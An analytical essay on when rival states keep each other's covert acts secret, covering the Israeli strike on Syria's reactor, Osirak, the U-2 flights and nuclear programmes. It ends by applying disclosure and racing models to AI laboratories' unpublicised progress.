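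Israel planned the raid so that Syria could deny it. Psychologists who had spent years profiling Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, argued that he might not retaliate if Israel left him what security officials called a "zone of denial". Syria had broken its obligations by not declaring the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so Assad also had reasons to keep the matter quiet. The military chose a small strike over a wide one, and Israel said nothing afterwards.

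Syria publicly acknowledged the Israeli intrusion but hid the target. Its news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes after they dropped munitions in the desert. A few weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building, while Syria's ambassador to the United Nations kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing. Syria then demolished what was left of the reactor and put up another building on the site.

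This case is easiest to fit to the definition of collusion if the hidden act is Syria's reactor. Israel knew about it, and could have embarrassed Syria and defended the raid by exposing it. Instead Israel kept Syria's secret. The records of why are unusually direct:

- The briefing before the mission instructed that nobody should attribute the attack to Israel, so as to reduce the risk of all-out war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018).
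- The Israeli military, quoted in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*, explained that it withheld the information while it was preparing for retaliation.
- Bush wrote in a memoir that Olmert rejected a suggestion to go public and wanted "total secrecy", to avoid forcing Assad to retaliate. Ynet's *Bush book sheds light on Israeli strike in Syria* quotes the passage.
- American officials told reporters seven months after the raid that if anyone had confirmed it, Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate". The transcript is in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

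The first of these is the most valuable because it predates the strike, so nobody wrote it to justify the decision afterward. For Korea, the explanation of Washington's silence depends heavily on what Nitze said later. None of these records shows who would have pressed Assad to retaliate. Carson stresses domestic hawks, while the Israeli psychologists seem to have been thinking about Assad's own humiliation.

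Syria's silence about the reactor is much weaker evidence for the theory. Assad was hiding a violation of Syria's commitments, so he would have had reason to stay silent even without any danger of war.

It is also hard to tell whether the denial prevented a war. Assad had avoided attacking Israel directly during its 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, so he might have held back anyway. But Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, took the danger seriously enough to argue for delaying the strike until the army was ready for a Syrian response. Andrew Tabler, an analyst who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people there believed the government and not the reports that Israel had struck a reactor. So within Syria the denial worked by creating doubt, as in the experiments, and Assad never had to explain away something everyone knew.

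The case also offers an answer to Weeks's question of why other governments stay silent when a state keeps its rival's secret. Israel asked them to, briefing Egypt and Jordan and urging their leaders not to comment. In Washington, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project. The secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, argued for honouring Israel's request, and she also wanted to protect negotiations with North Korea over its own nuclear weapons. Israel therefore had explicit understandings with friendly governments but at most a tacit one with Syria.

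An open secret, which other governments knew but Israel did not admit, also let Israel hope for both deterrence and calm. Israeli military papers quoted in Defense News' *Just declassified* (2018) measured the raid's success by whether it destroyed the reactor, prevented escalation and strengthened deterrence. A raid that nobody could trace to Israel would have deterred nobody, and a public boast might have provoked Assad.

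### How the secret came out

The silence ended in stages. In April 2008 American officials showed reporters photographs of the reactor and explained that the risk of a wider conflict had receded. This timing would be expected if fear of escalation had kept them quiet, but they also had more to gain by talking than before. They hoped to strengthen their position in the North Korean negotiations and to increase pressure on Iran and Syria, and members of Congress wanted to know more.

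Even then Washington was careful about what it said officially. At the background briefing, officials speaking anonymously spoke of an Israeli air strike. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released the same day, described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair" without mentioning Israel. Reporters could attribute the strike to Israel, but Washington had not formally accused or endorsed an ally.

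Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018, seven years into Syria's civil war. Fear of retaliation in 2007 can't easily explain such a long silence. Syria did not respond to the admission, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence*, and Assad had still never admitted to building a reactor.

Syria's position changed only after Assad lost power in late 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government gave inspectors access to al-Kibar and told them about nuclear material it had found. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Israel had bombed a reactor under construction, and reported that Syria had supplied the design information it should have declared. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the agency had about 73 tonnes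 of uranium metal under surveillance. Outsiders had been fairly sure about the reactor since 2008, but they could not hold Syria to a declaration about its uranium until it made one.

### What happened when Israel claimed a strike

Israel had bombed a reactor before, in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished research reactor in Iraq. Two days later the prime minister, Menachem Begin, took full responsibility at a press conference, and afterwards he called the attack a precedent for every future Israeli government. Spector and Cohen compare the reactions to the two raids in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*.

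In 1981 the United States temporarily suspended deliveries of F-16 fighters to Israel. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and the General Assembly later passed a harsh resolution by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. In 2007 no Arab government commented, North Korea was the only state to condemn the attack, and the Security Council did not debate it.

The contrast suggests that refusing to claim an attack can spare other governments from having to take a position on it. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, said in 2008 that governments in the region had held back because the countries involved had released so little authoritative information. But most of them stayed silent after the American briefing too, so the lack of information can't have been the only reason.

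The two reactors were also very different. Iraq had bought Osirak openly from France and allowed the IAEA to monitor it, while Syria had built al-Kibar in secret. Spector and Cohen add that Syria was isolated, even among Arab states, and that many Arab governments may have been pleased to see its programme set back. Those differences might have produced a milder reaction even if Olmert had held a press conference like Begin's.

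There is less evidence that Israel was worried about legal precedent, which does not appear as a reason in any of the records from 2007. After a later reported strike in Syria, Giora Eiland, a former Israeli national security adviser, suggested in The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* that avoiding legal scrutiny might be a secondary reason for silence. That seems about right for 2007 as well.

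The Osirak strike is also some evidence against the argument that acknowledgement forces a victim to respond. Begin publicly claimed the attack, and Iraq did not go to war with Israel over it. However, Iraq was already fighting Iran and has no border with Israel, while Syria has one and could have retaliated much more easily.

### Satellites, phones and amateur investigators

Satellite images and amateur investigations have made covert acts easier to expose. In the University of Chicago podcast, Carson gave the example of the effort to establish who had shot down an airliner over Ukraine. He did not think secrecy had become impossible, and Winter-Levy reports his suggestion that governments may instead rely more on open secrecy.

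American analysts found the building at al-Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was for, because Syria had added thin walls and a light roof to hide its shape. They became confident only when they could match the satellite images to photographs from inside. Investigators with commercial images might have found a destroyed building in the desert without being able to prove that it had held a reactor.

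Better evidence most weakens denials that work by creating doubt, such as those in the experiments. It weakens denial as a signal of restraint much less, because the rival government knew the truth anyway. The legal reason for denial also still holds, since it depends on what a state admits. Governments can still avoid taking an official position, but their spokespeople will have to decline to comment on photographs that everyone has seen.

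A government that detects a rival's hidden act may stay silent to protect its sources. But once an investigator publishes a satellite image of A's minelayer, B can accuse A without revealing its own sources, so protecting them no longer explains B's silence.

American strikes on Iran in the autumn of 2026 show that an official denial can continue alongside public reports. On 2 November President Donald Trump said of Iran that "we haven't been doing any fighting for months." The same day an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that US forces had just struck Iranian targets, and Iranian state television reported explosions on Qeshm Island (Backus 2026, *US Strikes Iran as Trump Says ‘We Haven’t Been Fighting for Months’*). The Wall Street Journal reported that limited, unannounced strikes had been going on for weeks while Qatar mediated talks between the two countries (cited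 in Ben Ari 2026, *Trump talks peace, US secretly strikes Iran*). Later that month NBC News reported that the two sides were exchanging attacks nearly every day and that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its own strikes (cited in DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*).

Officials, rather than amateur investigators, revealed this secret, and Trump could keep describing the war as "effectively over". Fear of escalation is only one possible reason for the secrecy. Trump made the remark the day before the midterm elections, when voters were worried about the cost of living and petrol cost more than four dollars a gallon, so the administration had good reason to hide continued fighting from a public that wanted it to end. It may also have wanted to protect the talks. The attacks have continued despite the silence, although open ones might have been larger. Calling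 this collusion would require evidence that Tehran was also playing down the strikes, and that it did so because it feared a wider war.

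## Silence about weapons programmes and spy flights

Israel was willing to keep quiet about Syria's reactor in 2007, but it still destroyed it. Unlike a hidden air battle, which ends when the aircraft land, a hidden weapons programme can keep growing as long as others leave it alone. Carson is cautious about applying the theory outside war, and told E-International Relations that secrecy about covert action in peacetime often has other causes.

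Silence has a greater downside in peacetime because the harm from leaving a rival's weapons programme alone, s in the earlier inequality, rises every year that the programme continues. But this counts against silence only if speaking out would slow the programme or help the silent state prepare for it. If state A will finish its bomb whatever anyone says, state B suffers much of the harm either way. B can also prepare in secret, up to a point. A classified budget can cover a few laboratories, but a large build-up needs votes from a legislature and help from allies, and both will want to know what it is for.

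Publicity is also less dangerous in peacetime. B's hawks have no attack to avenge, so they are more likely to demand new weapons than air strikes. An arms race is expensive and may end in war, but governments have years to reconsider, while in a cycle of retaliation they may have only days. This suggests that rivals keep quiet about each other's programmes less often than about each other's pilots. A may also want to reveal its weapon eventually, because the weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

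### How exposing one violator can create another

In peacetime, governments may worry more about how other countries will react than about how hawks at home will. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, challenged the common view that exposing violations strengthens international rules. They argue that exposure can weaken the rules in two ways. Through the pessimism mechanism, a government that learns of widespread cheating may conclude that cheating carries little stigma. Through the threat mechanism, a government that learns a neighbour or enemy is building a bomb may want one for its own defence, whatever it thinks of the rules.

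The model has three states, A, B and E. A decides whether to start a secret nuclear programme. E, an enforcer with better intelligence than the other two, finds out and decides whether to publish what it knows. If E publishes, A can give up the programme or continue and accept a punishment that is heavy or light depending on E's leverage. B, which knows only what E publishes, then decides whether to build weapons too.

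In simplified notation, let b be what B gains from nuclear weapons when A has none, d the extra security they give B when A has them, and c what B loses by breaking the rules. If B thinks the chance that A has a hidden programme is r, it holds back as long as b + rd is less than c. Suppose b = 3, d = 4 and c = 5, which are invented values. If E exposes a programme that A won't give up, r is 1 and B builds weapons, because 7 is more than 5. If E stays silent, B holds back unless it thinks a hidden programme is more likely than not.

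E should therefore publish unless A would carry on regardless and B would respond by arming. But B can work this out too, so E's silence reassures B less when E has little leverage over A. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that A wants the bomb badly enough to start a programme. If E could make A stop in three cases out of four, its silence would leave a 27 percent chance of a hidden programme. If E could do so in only one case out of four, the chance would be 53 percent, and B would build weapons despite E's silence. B might even be arming against a programme that did not exist. Carnegie and Carson accept that an enforcer who hides violations can weaken the rules it wants to protect.

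The algebra supports only the threat mechanism. Pessimism would have to work by lowering c, a state's gain from complying. But Carnegie and Carson assume that this gain doesn't depend on how many other states comply, so c stays the same when B learns that A has cheated. The case for the pessimism mechanism therefore depends on the historical evidence.

### What Washington hid

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after the rule against new nuclear powers took shape in the late 1960s. They used declassified documents to judge whether American officials expected a programme to stop under pressure, and whether those officials expected other states to arm in response.

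| | Officials expected the programme to stop | Officials expected it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would arm** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |
| **High risk that others would arm** | Publicised: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

All 13 fit the prediction, though Carnegie and Carson concede that Washington had other reasons to keep quiet about Pakistan. They also judged the documents themselves, and they count private warnings to other governments as publicity.

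Publicity can help stop a weapons programme, as it did in South Korea. In 1975 American officials concluded that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear bomb, and worried about how Japan and North Korea would react. But they had great leverage, including $225 million a year in military aid. They consulted possible suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut support, and South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Officials doubted that pressure would work on Brazil, but they had little reason to hide its programme, because Argentina, the neighbour most likely to react, was holding nuclear talks with Brazil and did not expect it to build a bomb.

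Israel's nuclear programme is the main case of silence. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give up the programme and that Washington could not force one to. The remaining goal was to keep the weapons secret, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give them up.

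American documents from the time contain both fears that Carnegie and Carson describe. Officials thought that Arab governments might ask for the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons, and that Moscow would find it harder to refuse once Israel's bomb was an established fact. Officials also warned in a State Department memo that other countries able to build nuclear weapons would be more likely to do so and less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which all but five members renounce them. The New York Times reported that officials were particularly worried about India, Japan and Sweden.

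The secrecy did not have to be complete. In 1960 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had warned publicly of a possible Israeli arsenal, and in July 1970 the New York Times reported that Washington assumed Israel had a nuclear bomb or the parts for one. Officials had expected such leaks but hoped that enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

The Israeli case is good evidence that a government may hide another state's programme when it can't stop it. But it is not tacit collusion between rivals, because Israel was a friend and the two leaders made a deal. Carnegie and Carson reject the idea that Washington simply covered for its allies, since it also kept quiet about India and Iraq, which were not allies. The exposure of South Korea and Taiwan also counts against that idea. But Washington was helping Iraq in its war with Iran during the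 1980s, and the clearest adversaries in the sample, Libya, North Korea and post-1990 Iraq, all had their programmes exposed. According to the model, this was because officials expected those three to give way, though they were wrong about North Korea. The sample therefore contains no open enemy that Washington protected.

However, one of the fears about Israel did concern a rival. It was that publicity might push Moscow into a nuclear guarantee that it would rather not give. In that case, Arab governments would have put the kind of pressure on Moscow that domestic hawks put on leaders in Carson's account of war.

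### The flights that Moscow tracked

Moscow's response to American spy flights is a better test of whether rivals keep quiet in peacetime. The U-2 spy plane flew at about 21 kilometres, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. The CIA first sent one over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, after assuring President Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably miss it. The radar operators detected it but lost track of it around Leningrad.

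A State Department historical summary explains that Moscow saw no advantage in raising the flights publicly without proof, because this would have drawn attention to its inability to shoot the aircraft down. That explanation fits the later years fairly well, but it overlooks Moscow's initial response.

| American flights | Soviet response | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| U-2s, 4 to 9 July 1956 | Protest note, then a letter to the UN Security Council | Yes |
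| U-2 over Soviet Armenia, 20 November 1956 | Protest note | No |
| Three converted bombers over Vladivostok, December 1956 | Protest note | Yes, by January, when Washington printed the exchange |
| U-2 over the Soviet Far East, March 1958 | Notes in March and April | Not at first |
| U-2 over nuclear and missile sites, 9 April 1960 | No protest | No |
| U-2 near Sverdlovsk, 1 May 1960 | Shot it down and displayed the wreckage | Yes |

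On 10 July, the Soviet Embassy (1956) delivered a note giving the routes and times of flights, including one that had reached 320 kilometres into Soviet territory. The ambassador described the complaint to reporters on the way out, according to *Soviet Protest Rejected* (1956) in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Two days later the USSR took the matter to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956). But in its note the embassy avoided accusing Eisenhower personally by blaming "certain circles" in the United States for trying to spoil relations.

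Eisenhower stopped the flights on the evening the protest note reached the White House, and no U-2 crossed into Soviet territory again until November. He told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that the United States would react drastically to similar Soviet flights. He also feared that Americans would be shocked to learn that their country had broken international law, which gave him a reason for secrecy unrelated to hawks.

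Private protests could also curb spy flights. After the flight of March 1958, Eisenhower said that the Soviets might mistake such an operation for an attack and start a nuclear war, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He halted overflights for 16 months, while Washington told Moscow that it could not determine whether any American military aircraft had been nearby. But Moscow had kept the option of publishing its protest. Elbrick (1958), in *Proposed Reply to Soviet Aide-Memoire of March 5, 1958*, warned the secretary of state that Moscow had written it "with a view to possible release", perhaps during its campaign for a summit meeting.

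Soviet leaders had other reasons for their silence, according to Sergei Khrushchev's recollections in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (2026). His father Nikita, the Soviet leader, was reluctant to protest even in 1956 because he thought the Americans would enjoy Soviet helplessness. For much the same reason, he did not mention the flights when he met Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959. He also feared the West might be tempted to attack if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was.

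A son's memoir is weaker evidence than a Kremlin record, but the timing supports it. Khrushchev spoke up in May 1960, once he had shown that he could shoot the aircraft down, as we would expect if he had kept quiet to hide weakness. If he had kept quiet to avoid a wider conflict, he had good reason to stay quiet then, because a summit in Paris was two weeks away. This fits Shulsky's explanation of silence better than Carson's.

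Khrushchev's silence may also have misled Eisenhower. Sergei Khrushchev suggests that the president took Khrushchev's failure to complain at Camp David as a sign that Moscow had come to accept the flights. When Moscow did not protest about the flight of 9 April 1960 either, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought Moscow was virtually inviting another. Carson describes silence as a signal of restraint, but Eisenhower and Kistiakowsky seem to have taken it as permission.

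On 1 May a Soviet missile shot down the next U-2. Washington put out a cover story about a weather aircraft, and Moscow then revealed that it had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Moscow also published a collection of material on the affair, including *Pravda* articles and comments from protest meetings. The surviving contents list in the CIA's *Soviet Version of the U-2 Incident* runs to page 188.

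Even then Khrushchev left Eisenhower a way out by suggesting the president had probably not known about the flights. Eisenhower took personal responsibility instead, and the Paris summit collapsed. Time's *The Fellow Traveler* judged that this must have been a bitter blow to Khrushchev, who had been telling colleagues he could handle Eisenhower. The affair supports Carson's view of acknowledgement better than his view of silence. Khrushchev could denounce the flight and still hope to deal with Eisenhower, but that became much harder once Eisenhower accepted responsibility. The affair also shows that publicity could do serious diplomatic damage without starting a war.

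Secrecy about the U-2 flights made American hawks more suspicious. The US Air Force had estimated that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of a new heavy bomber, but the July 1956 flights photographed nine bomber bases and found none. When the CIA lowered its estimates, members of Congress who did not know about the U-2 suspected political interference. When senators questioned Allen Dulles sharply about Soviet missiles in January 1960, he could not mention the photographs. Secrecy about an air battle can keep the public calm, but in this case Americans already knew that the Soviet Union was building missiles and could only guess how many.

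### Why satellites were easier to tolerate

The two powers came closer to mutual silence about reconnaissance satellites. The United States first recovered film from one in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own satellites by 1962. Moscow at first condemned spying from space, but dropped the complaint once it was doing the same. In their 1972 arms control treaties, the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. The United States did not publicly confirm that it had photographic satellites until President Jimmy Carter did so in 1978.

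Satellites were easier to tolerate than the U-2 because they carried no pilot to capture and did not enter national airspace. Both powers also had them, so a government that campaigned against its rival's satellites would have put its own at risk. Each also had some interest in letting its rival see that it was not preparing an attack. But tolerating a rival's satellites is easier than tolerating its secret lead in weapons. From 1972 the two powers also had an explicit agreement, so the arrangement was no longer purely tacit.

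### Truman and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it, and Truman publicly revealed the test within weeks. Soon after the explosion, an American aircraft collected radioactive traces in the air. They triggered the American detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes, according to the National Security Archive. Burr, a historian there, reports that the head of the CIA told Truman on 9 September that the most likely explanation was an atomic explosion in Asia. American scientists analysed more samples, and the US government secretly consulted the British.

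Truman announced the Soviet atomic explosion on 23 September. He said that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed (Truman Library, 1949). The British and Canadian governments made their own announcements at the same time, according to a newspaper report headlined *Russians Have Bomb*. The Soviet news agency responded evasively, referring to blasting for construction work and saying that the Soviet Union had long known the secret of the bomb.

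Less than two years after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Truman hid the role of Soviet pilots in Korea. He had less to fear from publicity about the test and less to gain from keeping it secret. Unlike the pilots' attacks, the test had killed no Americans and called for no immediate military reply. The secret was also unlikely to last, since three governments and many scientists shared it, and Moscow could have announced the bomb whenever it chose.

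Publicity might still have speeded up the arms race. On 31 January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman publicly ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. But many of those who pressed for it, such as the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, had access to nuclear secrets. They would have known about the Soviet test and had the same argument for a bigger bomb even if Truman had told the public nothing.

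Publicity did make it harder for Truman to refuse or delay the superbomb, though much of that publicity concerned the American weapon. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned on television that the United States was working on one. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded that at the meeting where Truman made his decision, the president complained that Johnson's remark had caused so much talk and excitement that he had no real alternative. This is direct evidence of public pressure, but Truman may have been softening the blow for Lilienthal, who opposed a rush to build the bomb. Truman also asked whether the Russians could build one, and his advisers said they could.

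Publicity probably affected the timing of the decision more than its substance. The Soviet test alone would probably have led Truman to the same decision, but without publicity he might have taken longer and given more thought to first seeking an agreement with Moscow, as some scientists wanted. The announcement of the Soviet bomb also helped create the mood in which the senator's remark caused such a stir.

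### Programmes that rivals might leave unmentioned

Rivals are most likely to keep quiet about a weapons programme when exposure wouldn't stop it and would provoke a reaction they both want to avoid. The United States believed that exposure wouldn't stop Israel's nuclear programme, and feared it would lead other countries to seek nuclear weapons or Soviet protection. Rivals have little reason to stay silent when exposure could stop the programme, as in South Korea, or would provoke little reaction, as with Brazil.

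Rivals can also keep a weapons programme secret more easily if it needs no conspicuous test. A nuclear explosion scatters evidence that other governments can collect, and Israel's promise not to test helped make its nuclear ambiguity possible. Two rivals can keep a programme to themselves for longer when fewer other governments can detect it.

The silent state must also be able to protect itself without its public's help. If it can match the programme in secret, or has something similar of its own, as both powers did with satellites, it gives up less by saying nothing. For nearly four years, Khrushchev could not match the U-2 flights or stop them. He put up with them for most of that time while he waited for a missile that could reach the planes.

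The pace of a programme matters most when it gives its owner a growing advantage. A rival can safely watch a slow or limited programme for years, but a fast one may leave the rival too far behind to catch up. These conditions conflict, because a programme often becomes impossible to stop only when it is nearly complete. By then exposure may do little to hinder the programme, but the rival may need to tell its public and allies about it to fund a response.

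## What AI rivals can see of each other's unpublicised progress

Moscow could keep quiet about the U-2 flights because its radar had tracked them. A rival's progress in artificial intelligence can be much harder to detect. A company might train a model that finds software flaws better than any released model and use it internally for months without announcing it. Such progress is unpublicised even if a rival has found out about it.

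A company that hides a model from its competitor, to protect a lead or avoid being chased, is practising ordinary secrecy. Tacit collusion can begin only once the competitor has found out about the model, but an outsider would see the same silence in both cases. Economists' models of hiding from a rival help to show when silence can be explained without collusion.

### Warnings that reveal progress

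In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders patch the affected systems. Competitors could infer from the disclosure that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, asks why a laboratory would publish such a warning if a rival might respond by speeding up.

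In the model, laboratory A tests its own system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it does, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger and lets defenders reduce it, but does not describe how advanced A is. Laboratory B sees whether A has published, then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings its next research effort forward. Proof of danger makes rushing look riskier, which gives B a reason to slow down. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning also suggests that A has reached a milestone, which makes catching up more valuable to B.

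The result depends on these quantities:

- q is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced
- u is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before B gains by accelerating after a warning
- b is what A gains by publishing, through protection from an accident that would hurt both laboratories and through any outside reward
- K_H is what A loses if B accelerates when A is advanced, and K_L is the smaller amount it loses when it isn't
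- x is the chance that B accelerates after a warning.

Publishing also takes effort, because A must check the evidence and remove details that attackers could use. The amount of effort is equally likely to be any value between zero and a maximum, C.

If q is no higher than u, B never accelerates after a warning. If q is higher, B accelerates with probability x = b/b†, or with certainty if b is greater than b†, where

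b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 4, K_L = 2 and b = 2. Then b† = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6, and x = 2/5.6, so a warning has about a 36 percent chance of making B accelerate.

Advanced laboratories withhold more because they expect to lose more from being pursued. A laboratory publishes only if the cost of doing so is below b minus its expected loss from pursuit. That limit is about 0.57 for an advanced laboratory and 1.29 for a less advanced one. Given the same evidence of danger, a laboratory facing a cost of 1 would therefore publish if it were less advanced but not if it were advanced. If C = 10, about 6 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 13 percent of less advanced ones.

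B accelerates only some of the time because it would have reason to abandon either extreme. If B never accelerated, both types of laboratory would publish equally often, so 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would want to accelerate. Advanced laboratories would stop publishing if B always accelerated, and warnings would then give B no reason to do so. When B accelerates 36 percent of the time, exactly 40 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and B gains as much by waiting as by accelerating.

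With these numbers, the model also has an outcome in which no laboratory publishes, because each expects B to assume that any laboratory that does is advanced. Ding excludes this outcome because less advanced laboratories have more reason to publish, so B should assume that an unexpected warning came from one of them. This requires rather subtle reasoning from a worried competitor, so the silent outcome may be more durable in practice than in theory.

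Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings would produce more warnings but also more pursuit. If b rises from 2 to 3, the share of advanced laboratories that publish rises from 6 to 9 percent, but the chance that B accelerates after each warning rises to 54 percent. B still estimates a 40 percent chance that the sender is advanced, so anyone who studied only the published warnings would miss the change. Ding shows that, without outside rewards, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, because a laboratory publishes only if the protection is worth more to it than the harm from pursuit.

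A confidential channel to defenders works better. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.6 to A, a little less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. Half of the advanced laboratories that report then do so confidentially. The chance that a public warning makes B accelerate falls from 36 to 10 percent, and 16 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it in some form. This depends on B not seeing the confidential reports. The arrangement is secretive and perhaps beneficial, but it is not collusion, because A is mainly hiding the reports from B.

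The Mythos announcement is an imperfect example because Anthropic also published test results that showed the model's abilities directly. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but it had been running the programme since February. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release plans.

There is better evidence that laboratories react to rumours of each other's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A mathematical problem poses little of the danger in Ding's model, but the episode shows how quickly a laboratory can redirect its work.

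### When a lead discourages the rival

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to disclose their progress.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race in which a firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent. When a firm reveals its first breakthrough, its rival works less if it hasn't made one and harder if it has. A firm that knows its rival has made the first breakthrough therefore never reveals its own. If neither has revealed anything, a firm with a breakthrough reveals it at once only when research is hard and the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, both keep quiet because each expects the other to catch up soon. In intermediate cases, each wants the news out but prefers the other to go first.

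The drug industry shows a similar division. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that news of a strong rival's early clinical trial discouraged companies from investing in the same area of medicine, while news of a weak rival's trial encouraged them. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way.

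AI companies that are closely matched and competing for a very large prize should therefore hide their progress from each other, even if they don't fear a public reaction. A company far ahead might gain by revealing its progress. This reasoning applies less well to governments, because a firm that gives up on a patent saves money, while a government that thinks it has lost an AI race may fear for its security and consider sabotage.

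### How visibility changes risk-taking

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that whether rivals behave more safely when they can see each other's progress depends on how close they learn they are. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and each must trade performance against safety. The states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close.

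Mutual knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins, and the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals the gap in capability divided by the states' enmity. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each state would lose if the other won. If enmity is 0.9, the leader has a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster with a gap of 0.45, but only a 10 percent chance with a gap of 0.09.

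The paper's historical examples are also mixed on whether secrecy restrains a race. The Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led Washington to speed up a programme it had neglected. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and did not set off a race. But uncertainty about the size of the Soviet force drove the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. Khrushchev, who kept quiet about the U-2 partly to hide Soviet weakness, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By the time Washington learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet force, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

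In this model, "public information" means only that both states know each other's capabilities. Voters and other countries don't appear in it. A secret that two rivals share would count as public, so colluding rivals would get whatever safety or danger comes from knowing each other's capabilities, even if nobody else knew the secret.

How quickly a firm can tell that its rival has stopped also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms, each of which would eventually prefer to stop if the other did. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. When the news travels too slowly, both may race forever, each because the other does, and disaster is then certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. A firm that is only moderately confident that its rival would ever stop may respond to quicker news by waiting for the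 rival to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, examines the gap between internal and released models. Two firms try to advance no faster than safety research, but each learns of the other's progress only after a lag, L. If safety research advances at a fraction g of a firm's top speed, a firm that secretly races builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed. When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms can't sustain restraint if the lag is long enough. When the risk is very high, they can hold back whatever the lag, and when it is low, they won't hold back even if the lag is short.

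Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator with access to their research. Their model includes just the two firms, so the evaluator would need to inform only the rival. Real evaluators might also need to inform governments and the public, who bear the risk too.

### What a rival government can detect

Governments have more ways than companies to find out what a rival is doing, but some parts of AI development are still very hard to see.

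| Evidence | What a rival can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where they are, how large they are and roughly how much power they use | Whether they are training an advanced model or serving ordinary customers |
| Chips | How much computing power the developer could assemble | How efficiently the developer uses it |
| Hiring and scientists' activities | Which kinds of expertise and research the developer is seeking | Whether the research has succeeded |
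| Released models | How well they perform, and more if the developer publishes the model itself | How far ahead the internal models are |
| Algorithms and training methods | Little, unless the developer publishes them or someone leaks or steals them | Whether a breakthrough has made the visible hardware much more useful |
| Unreleased models | Hints from warnings and rumours, or more from spying | What they can do, and how soon they will improve |

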